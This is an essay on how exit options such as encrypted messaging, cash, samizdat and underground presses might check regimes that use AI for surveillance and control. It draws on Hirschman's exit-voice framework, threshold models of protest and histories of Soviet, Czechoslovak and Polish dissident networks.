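# Exit options and parallel infrastructure as a check on AI-assisted regimes

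## What are exit options, and what would it mean for AI to entrench a regime?

An exit option is an alternative to a service or institution that a regime controls, one that a person could switch to without too much expense, hardship or risk. Someone who suspects that the police read text messages can move to an encrypted app. Someone whose bank account the government could freeze can keep cash or use decentralised finance, in which programs on public blockchains (ledgers that many computers maintain jointly) handle payments, loans and trading instead of banks. Readers under censorship can copy forbidden texts by hand and pass them on, a practice Soviet dissidents called samizdat. Neighbours can practise mutual aid by feeding the family of a man who lost his job for signing a petition. These options all need people and equipment that the state does not control, such as software developers,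 couriers, money changers, servers and typewriters. Parallel infrastructure means the networks, tools and organisations that make exit possible.

Artificial intelligence strains these alternatives because it lets a government watch more people, censor more text and perhaps use more force with fewer human helpers. The worry is entrenchment, where a ruling group becomes so secure that elections, protest, elite splits and economic failure no longer remove it. Exit options matter here if they preserve at least some of these ways of removing a regime.

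### Exit, voice and loyalty

The economist Albert Hirschman supplied the basic vocabulary in his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. He asked what people do when a firm, club or government they depend on gets worse. They can leave, like a parent who moves a child from a state school to a private one, which Hirschman called exit. They can also press for improvement by complaining, campaigning or protesting, which he called voice. Loyalty is the attachment that keeps some members inside and speaking up even though they could leave. It was the loosest of his terms, and critics soon objected that he could use it to explain almost any outcome.

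Hirschman thought that exit often weakens voice. If the angriest parents take their children out of a bad school, the school loses the people who would have complained most, which may suit its managers. A dictator can benefit in the same way by letting critics emigrate. But in East Germany in 1989, exit and voice worked together. Hirschman returned to these terms in *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic* to explain how mass flight to West Germany and growing demonstrations in the big cities jointly brought down the communist government. Until then, people had mostly treated leaving and protesting as alternatives.

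People who use the exit options considered here stay in the country, unlike emigrants. Somebody who switches from a monitored phone line to an encrypted app still lives under the same police and has the same grievances, but now has a safer place to talk about them. This kind of exit could therefore strengthen voice, which emigration weakens. It could also make a bad government easier to live with. Political scientists have built models of bargaining and of protest thresholds to work out when each happens.

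### The parallel polis

Eight years after Hirschman's book, the Czech mathematician and Christian philosopher Václav Benda proposed a way to leave the state's institutions without leaving the country. His essay circulated in samizdat in May 1978 and later appeared in English as Benda (1991), *The Parallel 'Polis'*. Benda used *polis*, the Greek word for a city-state, to mean a community with its own public life. He wrote for Charter 77, a Czechoslovak human-rights movement that pressed the government to obey its own laws and the treaties it had signed, a tactic he thought shrewd but insufficient.

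Benda's alternative was fairly modest. According to his definition, quoted in *Civil Society and Art/Theory Producers as Parallel Polis?* (Colombi, 2020), most of the structures that mattered to public life were inadequate or harmful, and dissidents should gradually build parallel ones "capable, to a limited degree at least, of supplementing" what was missing. They should also use the official structures and humanise them where they could. Benda had in mind culture, teaching and science, the circulation of information, a shared economy among dissidents, and support from abroad. His models were the unofficial concerts and typewritten literature that already existed.

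Colombi finds Benda's idea of parallel structures vague about how they should relate to the official ones, which is the point that matters most to a ruler. Benda did not settle whether they should exist alongside official structures or push into them, or when their members should cooperate, confront or withdraw. Perhaps he left this open on purpose, because Charter 77 united liberals, reform socialists and people who wanted nothing to do with politics, and a stricter plan would have split them. The omission matters because an underground seminar that teaches what the university will not can prepare people to govern, or it can keep clever people too busy to protest.

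### How regimes end, and what AI might change

Regimes have ended through uprisings, splits within the elite, soldiers refusing orders, economic failure and foreign pressure, usually in some combination. Svolik (2012) distinguishes two problems that dictators face, controlling the population and sharing power with the elites who help them rule. Elites have been the greater threat. Of the dictators in Svolik's data, who served between 1946 and 2008, roughly two thirds lost power by unconstitutional means, and regime insiders overthrew more than two thirds of those.

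After the Arab Spring, Kendall-Taylor and Frantz argued in *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies* that popular protest was becoming a more common way for autocracies to fall, while coups accounted for a smaller share. In a later essay with Joseph Wright, which Democracy Digest excerpted, they called mass protest the most significant threat to the typical authoritarian regime. They also reported that the typical dictatorship lasted about ten years between 1946 and 2000 and has lasted nearly 25 since, and they connected the change with digital tools. The timing is consistent with that explanation but is weak evidence for it. Military regimes, which tend to be short-lived, made up 38 percent of autocracies between 1940 and 1990 and under 10 percent by the time of the earlier article, so part of the increase may reflect a different mix of regimes.

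*Risks of stable totalitarianism* (2024), published by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, makes the fullest case that AI could close these routes. It examines in turn the three forces that have always prevented a totalitarian regime from lasting for millennia: foreign enemies, internal resistance, and the difficulty of surviving a change of leader.

An uprising needs people who can find one another and agree on a time and place. Surveillance could identify them before they do, and censorship and targeted propaganda could keep each of them from learning how many others share their views. Plotters inside the palace also need secrecy, and a ruler can use the same cameras and message-scanning on ministers and generals. Better lie detection, if it is developed, would threaten conspirators most of all. On succession, 80,000 Hours imagines a dictator who leaves an AI system in charge of the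 army and the police with instructions to continue the regime, and who uses techniques such as digital error correction to keep the system's goals from drifting.

Rulers depend on soldiers who are willing to use force for them. In Petrograd in February 1917 the garrison joined the crowds, and the Tsar abdicated within days. Autonomous weapons could give one person the force of an army without soldiers who might refuse orders. AI would be less able to protect regimes from foreign pressure. Hitler, Mussolini and the Khmer Rouge all lost wars, and AI would protect a similar regime from defeat only if its systems were well ahead of its rivals', which most autocracies could not hope to achieve. It is least clear whether AI would protect rulers from economic failure. Economic failure brings rulers down when they can no longer pay the people who keep them in power, so AI would help if it produced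 wealth without those people or made them unnecessary.

80,000 Hours puts the chance of stable totalitarianism below 1 percent, based on what it describes as a highly simplified calculation, and adds that new technology might also help resistance movements share information. The estimate is for a chain of events in which a totalitarian regime arises, dominates much of the world and then makes itself permanent, so it should not reassure anyone about a single country. A government that used AI to stay in power for an extra forty years within its own borders would not count, though it would be a calamity for the people living there. Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration* covers more such cases, because it considers any small group or authoritarian leader who uses surveillance, persuasion and control technologies to entrench their rule.

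Some AI systems that could help entrench a regime are already in use. In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) traced six systems from conception to use in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia. The Russian system, Sfera, was introduced in the Moscow metro as a way to pay fares by facial recognition. By 2022 the authorities had used it to identify 141 residents whom they detained over protests. Many people with a record of protesting also said that police had arrested them just before big holidays, when they had no demonstration planned. This kind of coercion, which Sania and colleagues call anticipatory repression, comes before the act it is meant to prevent, so it targets the first step of an uprising.

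The Xinjiang policing platform in the same comparison suggests that such a system needs little intelligence. It collects biometric, medical, location and phone data on Uyghurs on an enormous scale, but uses fairly simple rules to select people for detention. We cannot tell from the study whether any of these governments will last longer because of these systems. Sania and colleagues looked for features that enable authoritarian practice and left whatever might counteract them to later work.

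Exit options affect some of the five routes more than others. Private messaging and underground publishing help protesters, and also the officials and officers who might defect if they could talk safely. Cash and decentralised finance weaken a ruler's control over who gets paid, but none of these tools can stop a drone attack.

### Hiding the message and hiding the speaker

The phone company that carries an ordinary text message can read it, and so can any government able to pressure the company. End-to-end encryption, which Signal and WhatsApp use, prevents this by scrambling the message on the sender's device so that only the recipient's device can unscramble it. The message is still readable on both people's phones, so police who make either person unlock their phone don't need to break the encryption.

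Encryption also does not hide metadata, which is everything about a communication other than its content, such as who wrote to whom, when, how often and how much. Suppose a civil servant who has never contacted a certain journalist sends her thirty messages on a Tuesday night, and her newspaper publishes a secret report on Thursday. An investigator can identify the civil servant as the likely source without reading the messages. Metadata is hard to hide because a service must know where to deliver a message. *Digital Threat Modeling Under Authoritarianism* (2025), an essay by the security expert Bruce Schneier on his site Schneier on Security, makes this point about the leading encrypted apps and adds that filling an address book with strangers to confuse analysts does little good.

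Other tools try to hide the speaker. A virtual private network, or VPN, sends a user's internet traffic through an encrypted tunnel to a server elsewhere, often abroad, which passes it on. The local internet provider can see only the connection to the VPN, and the traffic reaches the website from the VPN's address. But the VPN company can see both ends, so the user has to trust it instead of the local provider. Tor, a free network that volunteers run, is designed so that users don't have to trust anyone that far. It normally sends traffic through three relays, with a layer of encryption for each. The first relay receives the user's address and the last receives the site's, but no single relay has both. An opponent who can watch both ends may still match them by timing and volume. This is a form of traffic analysis, which means drawing conclusions from the timing, size and direction of encrypted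 data without decrypting it.

People also use VPNs and Tor as circumvention tools, to reach blocked websites. By default, neither hides the fact that someone is using it, which may matter most in a country where the tool itself invites suspicion. Schneier on Security recommends Signal over every other messaging app, but recommends WhatsApp in places where having Signal is incriminating, because everyone has WhatsApp. The large number of users there protects each of them. Engineers call a group of users who cannot be told apart an anonymity set.

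Schneier argues that encryption protects people against mass surveillance but cannot protect someone a capable state has singled out. Agents can hack that person's phone, but they have the staff and attention to do this to only so many people. Schneier notes that this limit already weakens when repression moves down to local officials who have time to read everyone's messages, and AI could weaken it further by doing the reading.

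### Four tests

A judgement on any particular alternative, from a hand-copied novel to a blockchain token, depends on four questions.

1. Can ordinary people use it? A safeguard for a few hundred experts is worth having, but it does not change what a ruler can do to a population. Cost, skill, habit and legal risk all count here, and so does whether one's friends and shopkeepers use it too.
2. Does it survive attack? Governments block apps, cut off the internet, raid print shops, infiltrate groups and arrest organisers. An alternative that works only until the week of the uprising fails when people need it most.
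3. Does it hide its users? This covers the speaker as well as the message, and the mere fact of use. It also covers ways of identifying people that never touch the network, such as a camera at a metro gate.
4. Does its use cost the ruler anything? People may withdraw money, labour, information or obedience, and a ruler who misses these has a reason to bargain. Hirschman's bad school shows how an exit can cost those in charge nothing.

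An exit option can do well on one measure and badly on another. A tool that only trained activists can manage may be very hard to break and still expose its users, because so few people have it that the police can visit them all. A tool with a hundred million users hides each of them better, but it usually has a company behind it, with offices, staff and an app-store listing that a government can threaten. And an alternative can be easy to use, robust and discreet but do little to check a ruler, who may tolerate it as long as people use it only to read novels.

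## How can an alternative that people could use weaken a ruler?

An exit option can weaken a ruler in four ways. People who could leave can bargain for better terms. People who can talk in private find out who agrees with them. Opponents with somewhere safe to work can last until a crisis gives them a chance to act. The police have to spend more to watch and punish people who have stopped using the channels the state controls. Only bargaining can work while nobody uses the alternative, so its effect is easy to overlook and hard to prove.

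### The price of staying

Suppose a farmer produces 100 a year under a ruler who can tax her as he likes. She could get 70 elsewhere, and leaving would cost her 10, so leaving is worth 60 to her. If the ruler takes 40, she keeps 60 and has no reason to go, but if he takes any more, she does better by leaving. If the alternative improves to 85, leaving is worth 75, and a ruler who was taking 40 has to cut the tax to 25 to keep her, which makes her 15 a year better off without moving.

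A ruler can weaken the new limit by making it harder to leave. If a fence and the threat of prison raise the burden of leaving from 10 to 40, an alternative worth 85 gives her only 45, and he can take 55, more than he could before the alternative improved. *A Little Lift in the Iron Curtain* (2025), a study of emigration from East Germany, cites data showing that 79 percent of today's autocracies restrict their citizens' foreign movement, against 4 percent of democracies. For an alternative inside the country, the burden of leaving includes the fine for owning a VPN, the risk of arrest, and the trouble of persuading friends to switch.

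*Exit, Voice, and the State* (Hirschman, 1978) collects cases in which people could leave a ruler easily. The anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss wrote in 1944 that Nambikuara families in central Brazil left to join another band when they found their chief too demanding, or bad at finding food in hard times. But free land did not protect everyone. Other scholars Hirschman cites linked it to slavery, since a lord who cannot keep workers by treating them well has a reason to hold them by force.

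All this assumes the ruler loses something when the farmer leaves. Her ruler loses the tax she would have paid each year, but a ruler whose income comes from oil may be glad if she goes.

Clark, Golder and Golder (2017) made this condition explicit with a formal game in *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics*. The government has taken something worth 1 from a citizen. She can leave, which is worth E to her. She can accept the loss, which is called loyalty in the model and is worth 0. Or she can protest, which lowers her payoff by c. If she protests, the government either gives back the 1 or ignores her, and if it ignores her she chooses again between leaving and accepting the loss. Keeping her is worth L to the government because of her taxes, work or political support.

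The game is solved backwards from its last move. A citizen whose protest the government has ignored will leave only if E is greater than 0. If it isn't, the government can ignore her and keep both the 1 and L. If E is greater than 0, the government ends up with 1 by ignoring her or L by giving way, so it gives way only when L is greater than 1. Protest works only if the citizen has somewhere better to go and the government would lose more by her departure than it gained by robbing her. In the game, complaining works because people could leave, so Clark and colleagues think Hirschman had the logic backwards when he wrote that people often decide whether to leave by asking whether complaining would work.

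They then add an earlier move, in which the government decides whether to take anything at all. A government that depends on citizens with good exit options now leaves them alone from the start, so they neither protest nor leave. This makes the bargaining mechanism hard to study, since a population may be quiet because the ruler is afraid to take from it or because it has nowhere to go.

The effect of an alternative also depends on how patient the ruler is. In a version of the game about taxes, moving one's money takes a year, so a ruler who overcharges collects once before the money leaves. When the farmer has the better alternative, his ruler can collect 25 every year, or 40 now and nothing afterwards. The ruler prefers the 25 as long as he values each year's revenue at least three eighths as much as the previous year's. A ruler who expects to lose power within the year takes the 40.

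This bargaining power also goes only to people who have an exit. According to Clark and colleagues, Mexican governments between 1876 and 1929 treated technically sophisticated industries well because the people in them had skills they could use elsewhere, and preyed on everyone else. An alternative that only engineers and bankers can use may win concessions only for them. Secrecy can spread the benefit. If a ruler cannot tell which citizens could leave, and thinks it likely enough that any given protester could, he may give way even to those who are bluffing. Clark and colleagues give the example of seventeenth-century England, where the crown had to bargain with merchants, wool producers and financiers because it found their wealth hard to count and could not simply seize it. Income from oil weakens the bargaining position of nearly all subjects at once, and machines that did their work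 would have the same effect.

### Finding out who else objects

A farmer with somewhere else to go can bargain with a ruler alone, but a protest needs many people, and each of them is safer if the others come. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) assigns each person a threshold, the number of others who must join before that person does. A rash person with a threshold of 0 will protest alone, while someone with a good job and three children may wait until eighty others have joined.

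Granovetter imagined a crowd of 100 people, each of whom will riot once a certain number of others are rioting. These thresholds run from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins, then the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If someone with threshold 2 takes the place of the person with threshold 1, the riot ends with one rioter, because nobody will join just one other person. A newspaper would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as respectable people watching one deranged man, even though 99 of the 100 people are the same.

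In general, if F(x) is the share of people with thresholds at or below x, and a share r has already joined, then F(r) will have joined a moment later. The crowd stops growing when F(r) equals r, which happens at 1 percent in the altered crowd. Real crowds are probably less sensitive to small changes in the mix of thresholds. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behavior reduces this sensitivity, presumably because someone who joins on a whim can fill a gap in the thresholds.

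The economist Timur Kuran added that people under a dictatorship don't know one another's thresholds, or even one another's opinions. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, Kuran (1989) attributed this to preference falsification, in which people who dislike the government hide their dislike as long as the opposition looks weak, which keeps it looking weak. Such a government can seem unshakeable and then lose its support after a minor event makes the opposition look slightly larger. *Now out of Never* applied the idea to Eastern Europe and argued that people who hid their views had misled everyone, including themselves, about the chances of an uprising.

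Private channels can help here. In the altered crowd, one person has threshold 0 and two have threshold 2. If those two are friends who can message each other safely, they can agree to go together. Each then has the two others he needs, the window-breaker and his friend. That puts three people in the square, which is enough for the person with threshold 3. The riot grows to 100 again, though neither friend's threshold has changed.

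Larger gaps between people's thresholds for joining are harder to close. If one person would break a window alone but everyone else would join only with at least thirty others, at least thirty people have to agree in advance. If one person in twenty is an informer, a pair has about a 10% chance of including one, and a group of thirty has almost an 80% chance. Encryption doesn't protect the group if a member shows the chat to the police.

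Some things can also be done only by public action. People have thresholds for joining a protest because the chance of arrest falls as the crowd grows, and a hundred promises to attend don't make the first people to arrive any safer. The chat also tells nothing to people outside it, including the shopkeepers, clerks and conscripts who have high thresholds and without whom the protest stays small. They can all see a full square at once, and each can see that the others have seen it. The general who has to decide whether his troops would shoot can see it too.

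Honest private conversation does not always help the opposition. Where most people really support the government, it will show opponents how few they are.

### Lasting until an opening, and making the police work

The threshold model also shows how a ruler can stop a crowd by arresting one person. If the person with threshold 0 in Granovetter's original crowd is arrested, the other 99 stay at home, because each will act only after someone else has. Refuge matters because it keeps people who would act first free and in contact with one another. People can also use a seminar in a flat or a group chat under false names to train replacements, so that one arrest no longer stops everyone else from acting.

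Opportunities to challenge a ruler often come from outside the opposition, through a lost war, a neighbour's open border or a sudden rise in prices. *Taking Voice Seriously*, a recent critique of models like that of Clark and colleagues, borrows an example from the political scientist Luis Medina, in which a dictator wonders whether he can safely multiply the price of water by five. Everyone needs water, so the increase would anger many people at once and lower their thresholds for protest. Opponents who already have leaflets, contacts and some idea of what to demand can act without first having to find one another. But people in a refuge put no pressure on a ruler while they wait. Many East Germans had retreated into private life and seldom spoke about politics, which hid their views from the secret police, the Stasi, and from each other.

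Raising the cost of surveillance weakens a ruler more steadily. Suppose fifty analysts at the phone company can scan the text messages of a million people. If a tenth of those people move to an encrypted app, the police can no longer read their messages at the exchange and have to rely on getting into phones or on friends and informers. If one officer can keep track of twenty people this way, 100,000 users would take up 5,000 officers, whom the ruler must pay and trust. He will probably leave most users alone and make an example of a few. Ten officers could watch 200 users, so this mechanism depends on numbers much more than refuge does. Cheap automated surveillance also undermines it more directly than the other mechanisms, because it depends on officers' time being expensive.

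East Germany put a good deal of official effort into discouraging people who asked to emigrate. According to *A Little Lift in the Iron Curtain*, officials usually rejected a first application automatically, to see whether the applicant would persist. They then showed applicants reports of misery in the West and letters from refugees begging to come home, and often had them or their relatives demoted, sacked or thrown out of university. First-time applicants rose from about 10,300 a year before a reform in late 1983 to 57,600 in 1984.

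### Does leaving drain protest?

Hirschman's original worry, however, was that exit removes the people who would have complained, and he applied it to whole countries. *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* suggested that Americans were conformist because they could always move somewhere else: "Why raise your voice in contradiction and get yourself into trouble" when you can go? Heins (2020) quotes a 1974 preface in which Hirschman recalled that most young German Jews, himself among them, had emigrated after Hitler took power and left a badly weakened community behind. He added that effective protest had been impossible whether one stayed or not, but he still traced the book to "a carefully repressed sense of guilt."

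The models partly support him. If the person with threshold 0 emigrates, Granovetter's crowd stays as quiet as if the police had arrested him, and the ruler doesn't have to pay to imprison him. The game of Clark and colleagues gives a similar result. Suppose leaving is worth 0.5 to a citizen, and protest would win back a benefit worth 1. If she loses 0.2 by protesting, she ends up with 0.8, so she protests. If repression raises that loss to 0.6, she would end up with only 0.4, so she leaves without protesting, even though the government would have given way if she had protested.

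People notice when others leave. In Granovetter's model, each person joins a protest once a certain number of others, their threshold, have joined. Suppose the ten people with the lowest thresholds emigrate, and the ninety who remain, with thresholds from 10 to 99, count each departure as an act of defiance. The person with threshold 10 has now seen ten such acts and protests, and the rest follow. This stretches the model, because ten people in Munich don't protect a demonstrator in Leipzig from arrest, but it still fits what happened in East Germany fairly well. Mueller argues in *Escape from the GDR, 1961-1989* that under authoritarian rule, leaving together is often the only collective action open to ordinary people.

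Hirschman changed his mind about the trade-off, at least for East Germany. *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic* responds partly to Detlef Pollack, a Leipzig sociologist who had watched the protests of 1989 closely and pointed out that they contradicted Hirschman's model. Some demonstrators chanted that they wanted out, and others answered that they were staying, which activists told Hirschman could mean "you won't get rid of us". The departures had provoked people who had no intention of going. Clark and colleagues explain the same events by leverage. East Germans had been quiet because they were trapped, and when Hungary opened its border with Austria in May 1989, they gained a way out, which gave the government a reason to listen to them. The two explanations are compatible, but they have different implications for exit options. If leverage explains the protests,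 a credible threat to leave should be enough, but if provocation does, people must actually leave and others must see them go.

Pfaff (2006), in *Exit-Voice Dynamics and the Collapse of East Germany*, argues that emigration encouraged protest up to a point, then weakened it. Mass departure gave protesters something to rally around, but a town that lost too many of its young people also lost the friendships through which people would have organised.

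Under East Germany's 1983 reform, an additional 65,200 people left, and the government used it to get rid of criminals and troublemakers. *A Little Lift in the Iron Curtain* uses East German prosecutors' crime records from before 1989 to compare counties with high and low emigration, before and after the reform. Ordinary crime fell by about 9 percent in the high-emigration counties relative to the others, as expected if emigration acts as a safety valve. But attempts to cross the border illegally rose by more than 200 percent. People had seen neighbours leave and had learned that making trouble improved their chances of a visa. In an internal report, the government complained that every exit it allowed produced one or two new applicants.

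This is better evidence about people's desire to leave than about protest. Attempted escapes account for the whole increase in political crime. Other political offences, such as insulting the state or resisting its officials, showed no clear change, so the study does not show that emigration either reduced or increased open dissent. East Germans also had a larger, richer and freer German state next door, whereas emigrants from most dictatorships give up much more by leaving.

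The visa system also helped the government identify potential rebels. The Stasi could not otherwise pick out most people who might have joined a revolt, because they looked like everyone else. Applying for a visa brought such hardship that anyone who persisted had shown how far he was prepared to go. Exit options at home can expose people in the same way, for example if the police can see who has installed a banned app.

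People who turn to alternatives inside the country can still join a protest, so if those alternatives weaken protest, they must do it by making people more comfortable. A man who can read foreign news and keep his savings in dollars has less to be angry about, and his threshold for joining a riot may rise from 1 to 10. In Granovetter's crowd, this would stop the riot just as surely as his emigration would. *Taking Voice Seriously* extends the point, warning that a half-good exit is too weak to frighten the ruler but good enough to keep people from organising. If leaving is easy, the threat to leave gives people power. If there is no way out, as with the price of water, they have to act together, and sometimes they do.

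Clark and colleagues set this possibility aside because they assume that citizens have already solved the problem of acting together. Whether an alternative falls into that middle zone depends a good deal on whether people use it alone. Savings hidden under a mattress make a household more comfortable but don't connect it with other people. A samizdat novel passes from person to person, so even readers who only want the story get to know a few people who can keep a secret.

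## What did underground networks achieve under communist surveillance?

People passed samizdat novels from hand to hand under governments that opened letters, tapped telephones and recruited their neighbours as informers. In 1989 communist rule broke down in six of the Soviet Union's European allies within about seven months. Underground networks are unlikely to explain this on their own, because communist rule broke down in Romania, which had almost no such networks, as well as in Poland, which had the largest.

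| | Size | Methods | How the police got in | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | A few hundred active dissidents | Typed newsletters, open letters | Pressed arrested members to testify | Police had nearly silenced them by 1983 |
| Czechoslovakia | About 1,900 signatories of Charter 77 by 1989 | Signed statements, typed books, seminars in flats | Informers, searches, pressure to emigrate | Communist leaders resigned in November 1989 |
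| Poland | Solidarity, a trade union with nearly 10 million members before the government suppressed it | Printed newspapers, strikes, aid to prisoners' families | Informers, traps in flats, amnesties | Talks, then an election that Solidarity won in June 1989 |
| East Germany | Perhaps 2,500 activists in mid-1989 | Groups that met in Protestant churches | Informers, some of them leading members | Mass protests, and an open Berlin Wall in November 1989 |
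| Romania | A handful of known dissidents | Letters smuggled to foreign radio stations | Informers, registration of typewriters | Revolt and the ruler's execution in December 1989 |

### Typewriters in Moscow and Prague

Dissidents in Moscow began typing the *Chronicle of Current Events* in April 1968. It reported arrests, trials and conditions in the labour camps, with hardly any comment. Typists layered thin paper with carbon paper to make perhaps six copies at once, and readers who wanted more retyped it. If six readers each typed six copies, they would add 36, and another round would add 216. Because readers made and passed on the copies themselves, the police had no printing press or mailing list to seize.

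News travelled back along the same chain. The fifth issue asked readers with information to give it to whoever had given them their copy, who would pass it on. It also warned them not to trace the chain themselves, in case people took them for informers. Most readers could therefore betray only two or three others.

The people near the start of the chain knew far more. In 1972 the KGB, the Soviet secret police, arrested Pyotr Yakir and Viktor Krasin, who gave evidence against many of their friends and recanted in public. The KGB also warned that each new issue would lead to arrests, not necessarily of the people who had produced it. The editors stopped publishing for about eighteen months. In May 1974 three dissidents openly took responsibility for distributing the *Chronicle*. By the end of 1980 one had emigrated and courts had sentenced the other two to labour camps. The *Chronicle* closed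 in 1983 after more than sixty issues.

Underground writing probably reached the most people by radio. Copies got to the West, and Radio Liberty, an American-funded station, read from them to Soviet listeners. The publicity embarrassed the Soviet government but did little to loosen its control at home.

Charter 77, the Czechoslovak human-rights movement for which Benda wrote, worked in the open. About 240 people signed its first declaration in January 1977, and it published its spokesmen's names and addresses. This openness left informers less to reveal, but it also showed the government whom to punish. Signatories lost their jobs, and their children lost university places. The philosopher Jan Patočka, one of the first three spokesmen, died in March 1977 after long interrogations. In 1979 a court imprisoned Benda and the playwright Václav Havel for their work on a committee that defended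 people its members considered unjustly prosecuted.

Even in 1989 only about one Czechoslovak in 8,000 had signed Charter 77. The group had not organised the student march in Prague that November. Crowds came out after police beat the marchers, and within two days Charter 77's members and their friends had set up Civic Forum, which negotiated with the government on the crowds' behalf. They could do this so fast because they had known and tested one another for twelve years.

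### A Polish weekly from paper to reader

The Polish government declared martial law on 13 December 1981. It interned thousands of Solidarity activists and seized most of the union's printing equipment. Within weeks, journalists from the union press were publishing *Tygodnik Wojenny* ("Wartime Weekly"), which ran until 1985. *Służba Bezpieczeństwa na tropie „Tygodnika Wojennego”* (Olaszek 2010) uses police files and interviews with the weekly's staff to reconstruct how it operated.

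Paper was often scarce. In June 1982 Piotr Stańczyk, who ran the technical side, told a contact that only one issue would appear in July because he was having trouble getting paper and wanted a holiday. The editors worked in separate groups, and some knew each other only by pseudonym. Once they had typed and laid out an issue, a photographer turned it into transparencies for a silk-screen stencil. Silk-screen printing forces ink through a fine mesh wherever the stencil leaves it open, so two people could do it in a private flat. Printers earned between 500 and 1,500 złoty for every 500 copies and changed flats from time to time.

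The printers did not know who brought the paper or who took the finished copies, which they handed over at a bus terminus in the south of Warsaw. Couriers carried bundles to people they called boxes, who held papers for others to collect. One worked at a press club and another was an elderly woman at home.

Stańczyk told his contact that two Warsaw workshops were printing 3,000 and 1,500 copies, and that Lublin was producing another 2,000. The police later estimated 1,000 to 3,000, probably because they had found only one group of printers. An archive catalogue lists a print run of 6,000 to 40,000 for NSZZ "Solidarność" Region Mazowsze's *Tygodnik Wojenny* (1982). Readers passed copies on, so the audience was larger than the print runs.

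Money came from readers, union funds and abroad. Days before martial law, Solidarity's leaders in Wrocław withdrew 80 million złoty in cash from the union's bank account and hid it with the local archbishop's help. Western trade unions, Polish émigrés and the American government later sent money, duplicators and ink. Seth Jones's history *A Covert Action* (2018) puts the CIA's share at under $20 million over the decade. Foreign money bought a lot because a month's wages in Poland were worth a few tens of dollars on the black market, but it also let the government describe the underground as a foreign operation.

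Stańczyk's contact was an informer whom the police called "Jacob". He had joined the weekly as its photographer on another agent's recommendation. For a time that summer the secret police helped produce the paper they wanted to close. In September 1982 the interior ministry's technicians prepared a masthead for it and developed film of a demonstration, though the pictures were illegible. Jacob's handlers also considered offering the editors a police-controlled house as a print shop, but decided that it would not look secret enough. By then the underground had exposed the agent who had recommended Jacob, and the editors soon cut off everyone connected with him.

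Jacob worked for counterintelligence, but a different unit, in the Warsaw police, was responsible for finding the weekly. Counterintelligence didn't share his reports until March 1983. Before then, the Warsaw police arrested Piotr Szubert, who ran the whole distribution network, but didn't realise who he was. He was carrying 150 copies when he walked into a flat where police were detaining every visitor. While he waited at headquarters, he tore up the notebook with his distribution figures and stuffed the pieces into the armchairs. The police released him after three months.

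The worst damage came from two printers whom the editors dismissed for printing extra copies to sell. The police caught one of them in June 1983, and he talked. Stańczyk and Jan Strękowski, the editor-in-chief, shut down the last workshop the printer knew about, claimed an amnesty for unspecified union activity and stepped back while others took over. In early 1984 the police were still looking for "Piotr". Stańczyk had given a prosecutor his name a few months earlier, but his official papers used his first name, Czesław, which he never went by.

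Much of this was luck, and the police had plenty of successes elsewhere. By the end of 1982 they had shut down 29 underground printing sites in Warsaw and seized 83 machines, but the number of periodicals in the city kept growing. The underground press could replace what it lost because its parts were small, cheap and separate. It also benefited because officers did not share their files, a weakness that record-matching software could remove.

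### What seven years of newspapers bought

Bibliographers have counted some 5,000 underground periodicals in Poland, mostly from the 1980s, according to Olaszek's *„Tygodnik Mazowsze”*, a history of the weekly closest to Solidarity's hidden leadership. *Tygodnik Mazowsze* published 290 issues between February 1982 and April 1989, and hundreds of people worked on it. Helena Łuczywo, who led its editors, guessed that 80 percent of their energy went into keeping the system running and not getting caught. The editors wrote down no addresses. They had two other women, one pregnant and the other a mother of three, memorise the whole network in case the police arrested the editors.

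In the spring of 1982 the paper printed a debate about the underground's purpose. Jacek Kuroń, a veteran dissident writing from prison, wanted Solidarity to prepare a mass uprising centred on a general strike. Zbigniew Bujak and Wiktor Kulerski, who led the Warsaw underground, preferred what became known as the long march, meaning years of scattered resistance, independent teaching and publishing, until a crisis forced the communists to democratise in both Poland and the Soviet Union. The leadership called a strike in November 1982, and it failed. The long march became the strategy by default, so the underground came to depend on a political opening that it could not create itself.

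Olaszek describes the underground press's readers as people who already identified strongly with the opposition, which suggests that the press kept a committed minority informed more than it won over the cautious. Wierzbicki quotes Bujak's later remark that the history of the underground was largely the history of its press, a modest assessment of a movement that had once stopped the country's factories.

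When a wave of strikes broke out in August 1988, most of the editors of *Tygodnik Mazowsze* were away for the summer, and one of them had to start the strike issue almost alone. Yet when the government decided it needed to talk, it talked to Lech Wałęsa, Solidarity's chairman. After seven years of arrests he still led an organisation that workers recognised, and he could persuade them to end the strikes. Solidarity's bargaining power came from the workers, but without the underground there might have been nobody able to use it.

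Surveillance may also have provoked some people to protest. *Does State Repression Spark Protests?* (Hager and Krakowski 2024) corrects their earlier comparison of 297 municipalities in the industrial region of Upper Silesia. Places with more secret police officers had more Solidarity strikes between 1980 and 1986, and residents there worked harder on the "voluntary" Saturdays the state demanded, which the study treated as a sign of less sabotage. But police go where they expect trouble, so the state may have assigned more officers to places that were already more likely to strike.

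To get round this, Hager and Krakowski used priests whom the secret police had recruited in the early years of communist rule, often by blackmail. These priests helped recruit other informers. The Church had posted them without knowing who would give in, so their locations were close to random. If the parishes that got such priests later had more officers and more strikes, it would be reasonable to think that policing caused the strikes.

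The original analysis adjusted for local differences such as wealth in only one of its two steps. Adjusting in both reduced the estimated effect of an extra officer on strikes from 0.15 standard deviations to 0.04, with a standard error of 0.05, so the true effect could easily be zero. The effect on sabotage remained. Hager and Krakowski still think their other evidence, including dissidents' accounts of their anger at being watched, supports an effect on protest, and they note that the corrected test has few observations. The safer conclusion is that people under closer watch worked more dutifully. Hager and Krakowski attributed this to activists keeping their members in line to avoid giving the police a pretext, but the Saturday figures stop in 1979, a year before Solidarity existed.

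### What the Stasi knew

In the 1980s the Stasi had about 85,000 regular employees and 142,000 informers, according to *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019). That was about one East German in 75. The Polish secret police had roughly 24,000 officers in a country with more than twice the population. Stasi informers kept their ordinary jobs, met an officer regularly and reported on friends and colleagues. The Stasi generally chose them itself and turned away volunteers.

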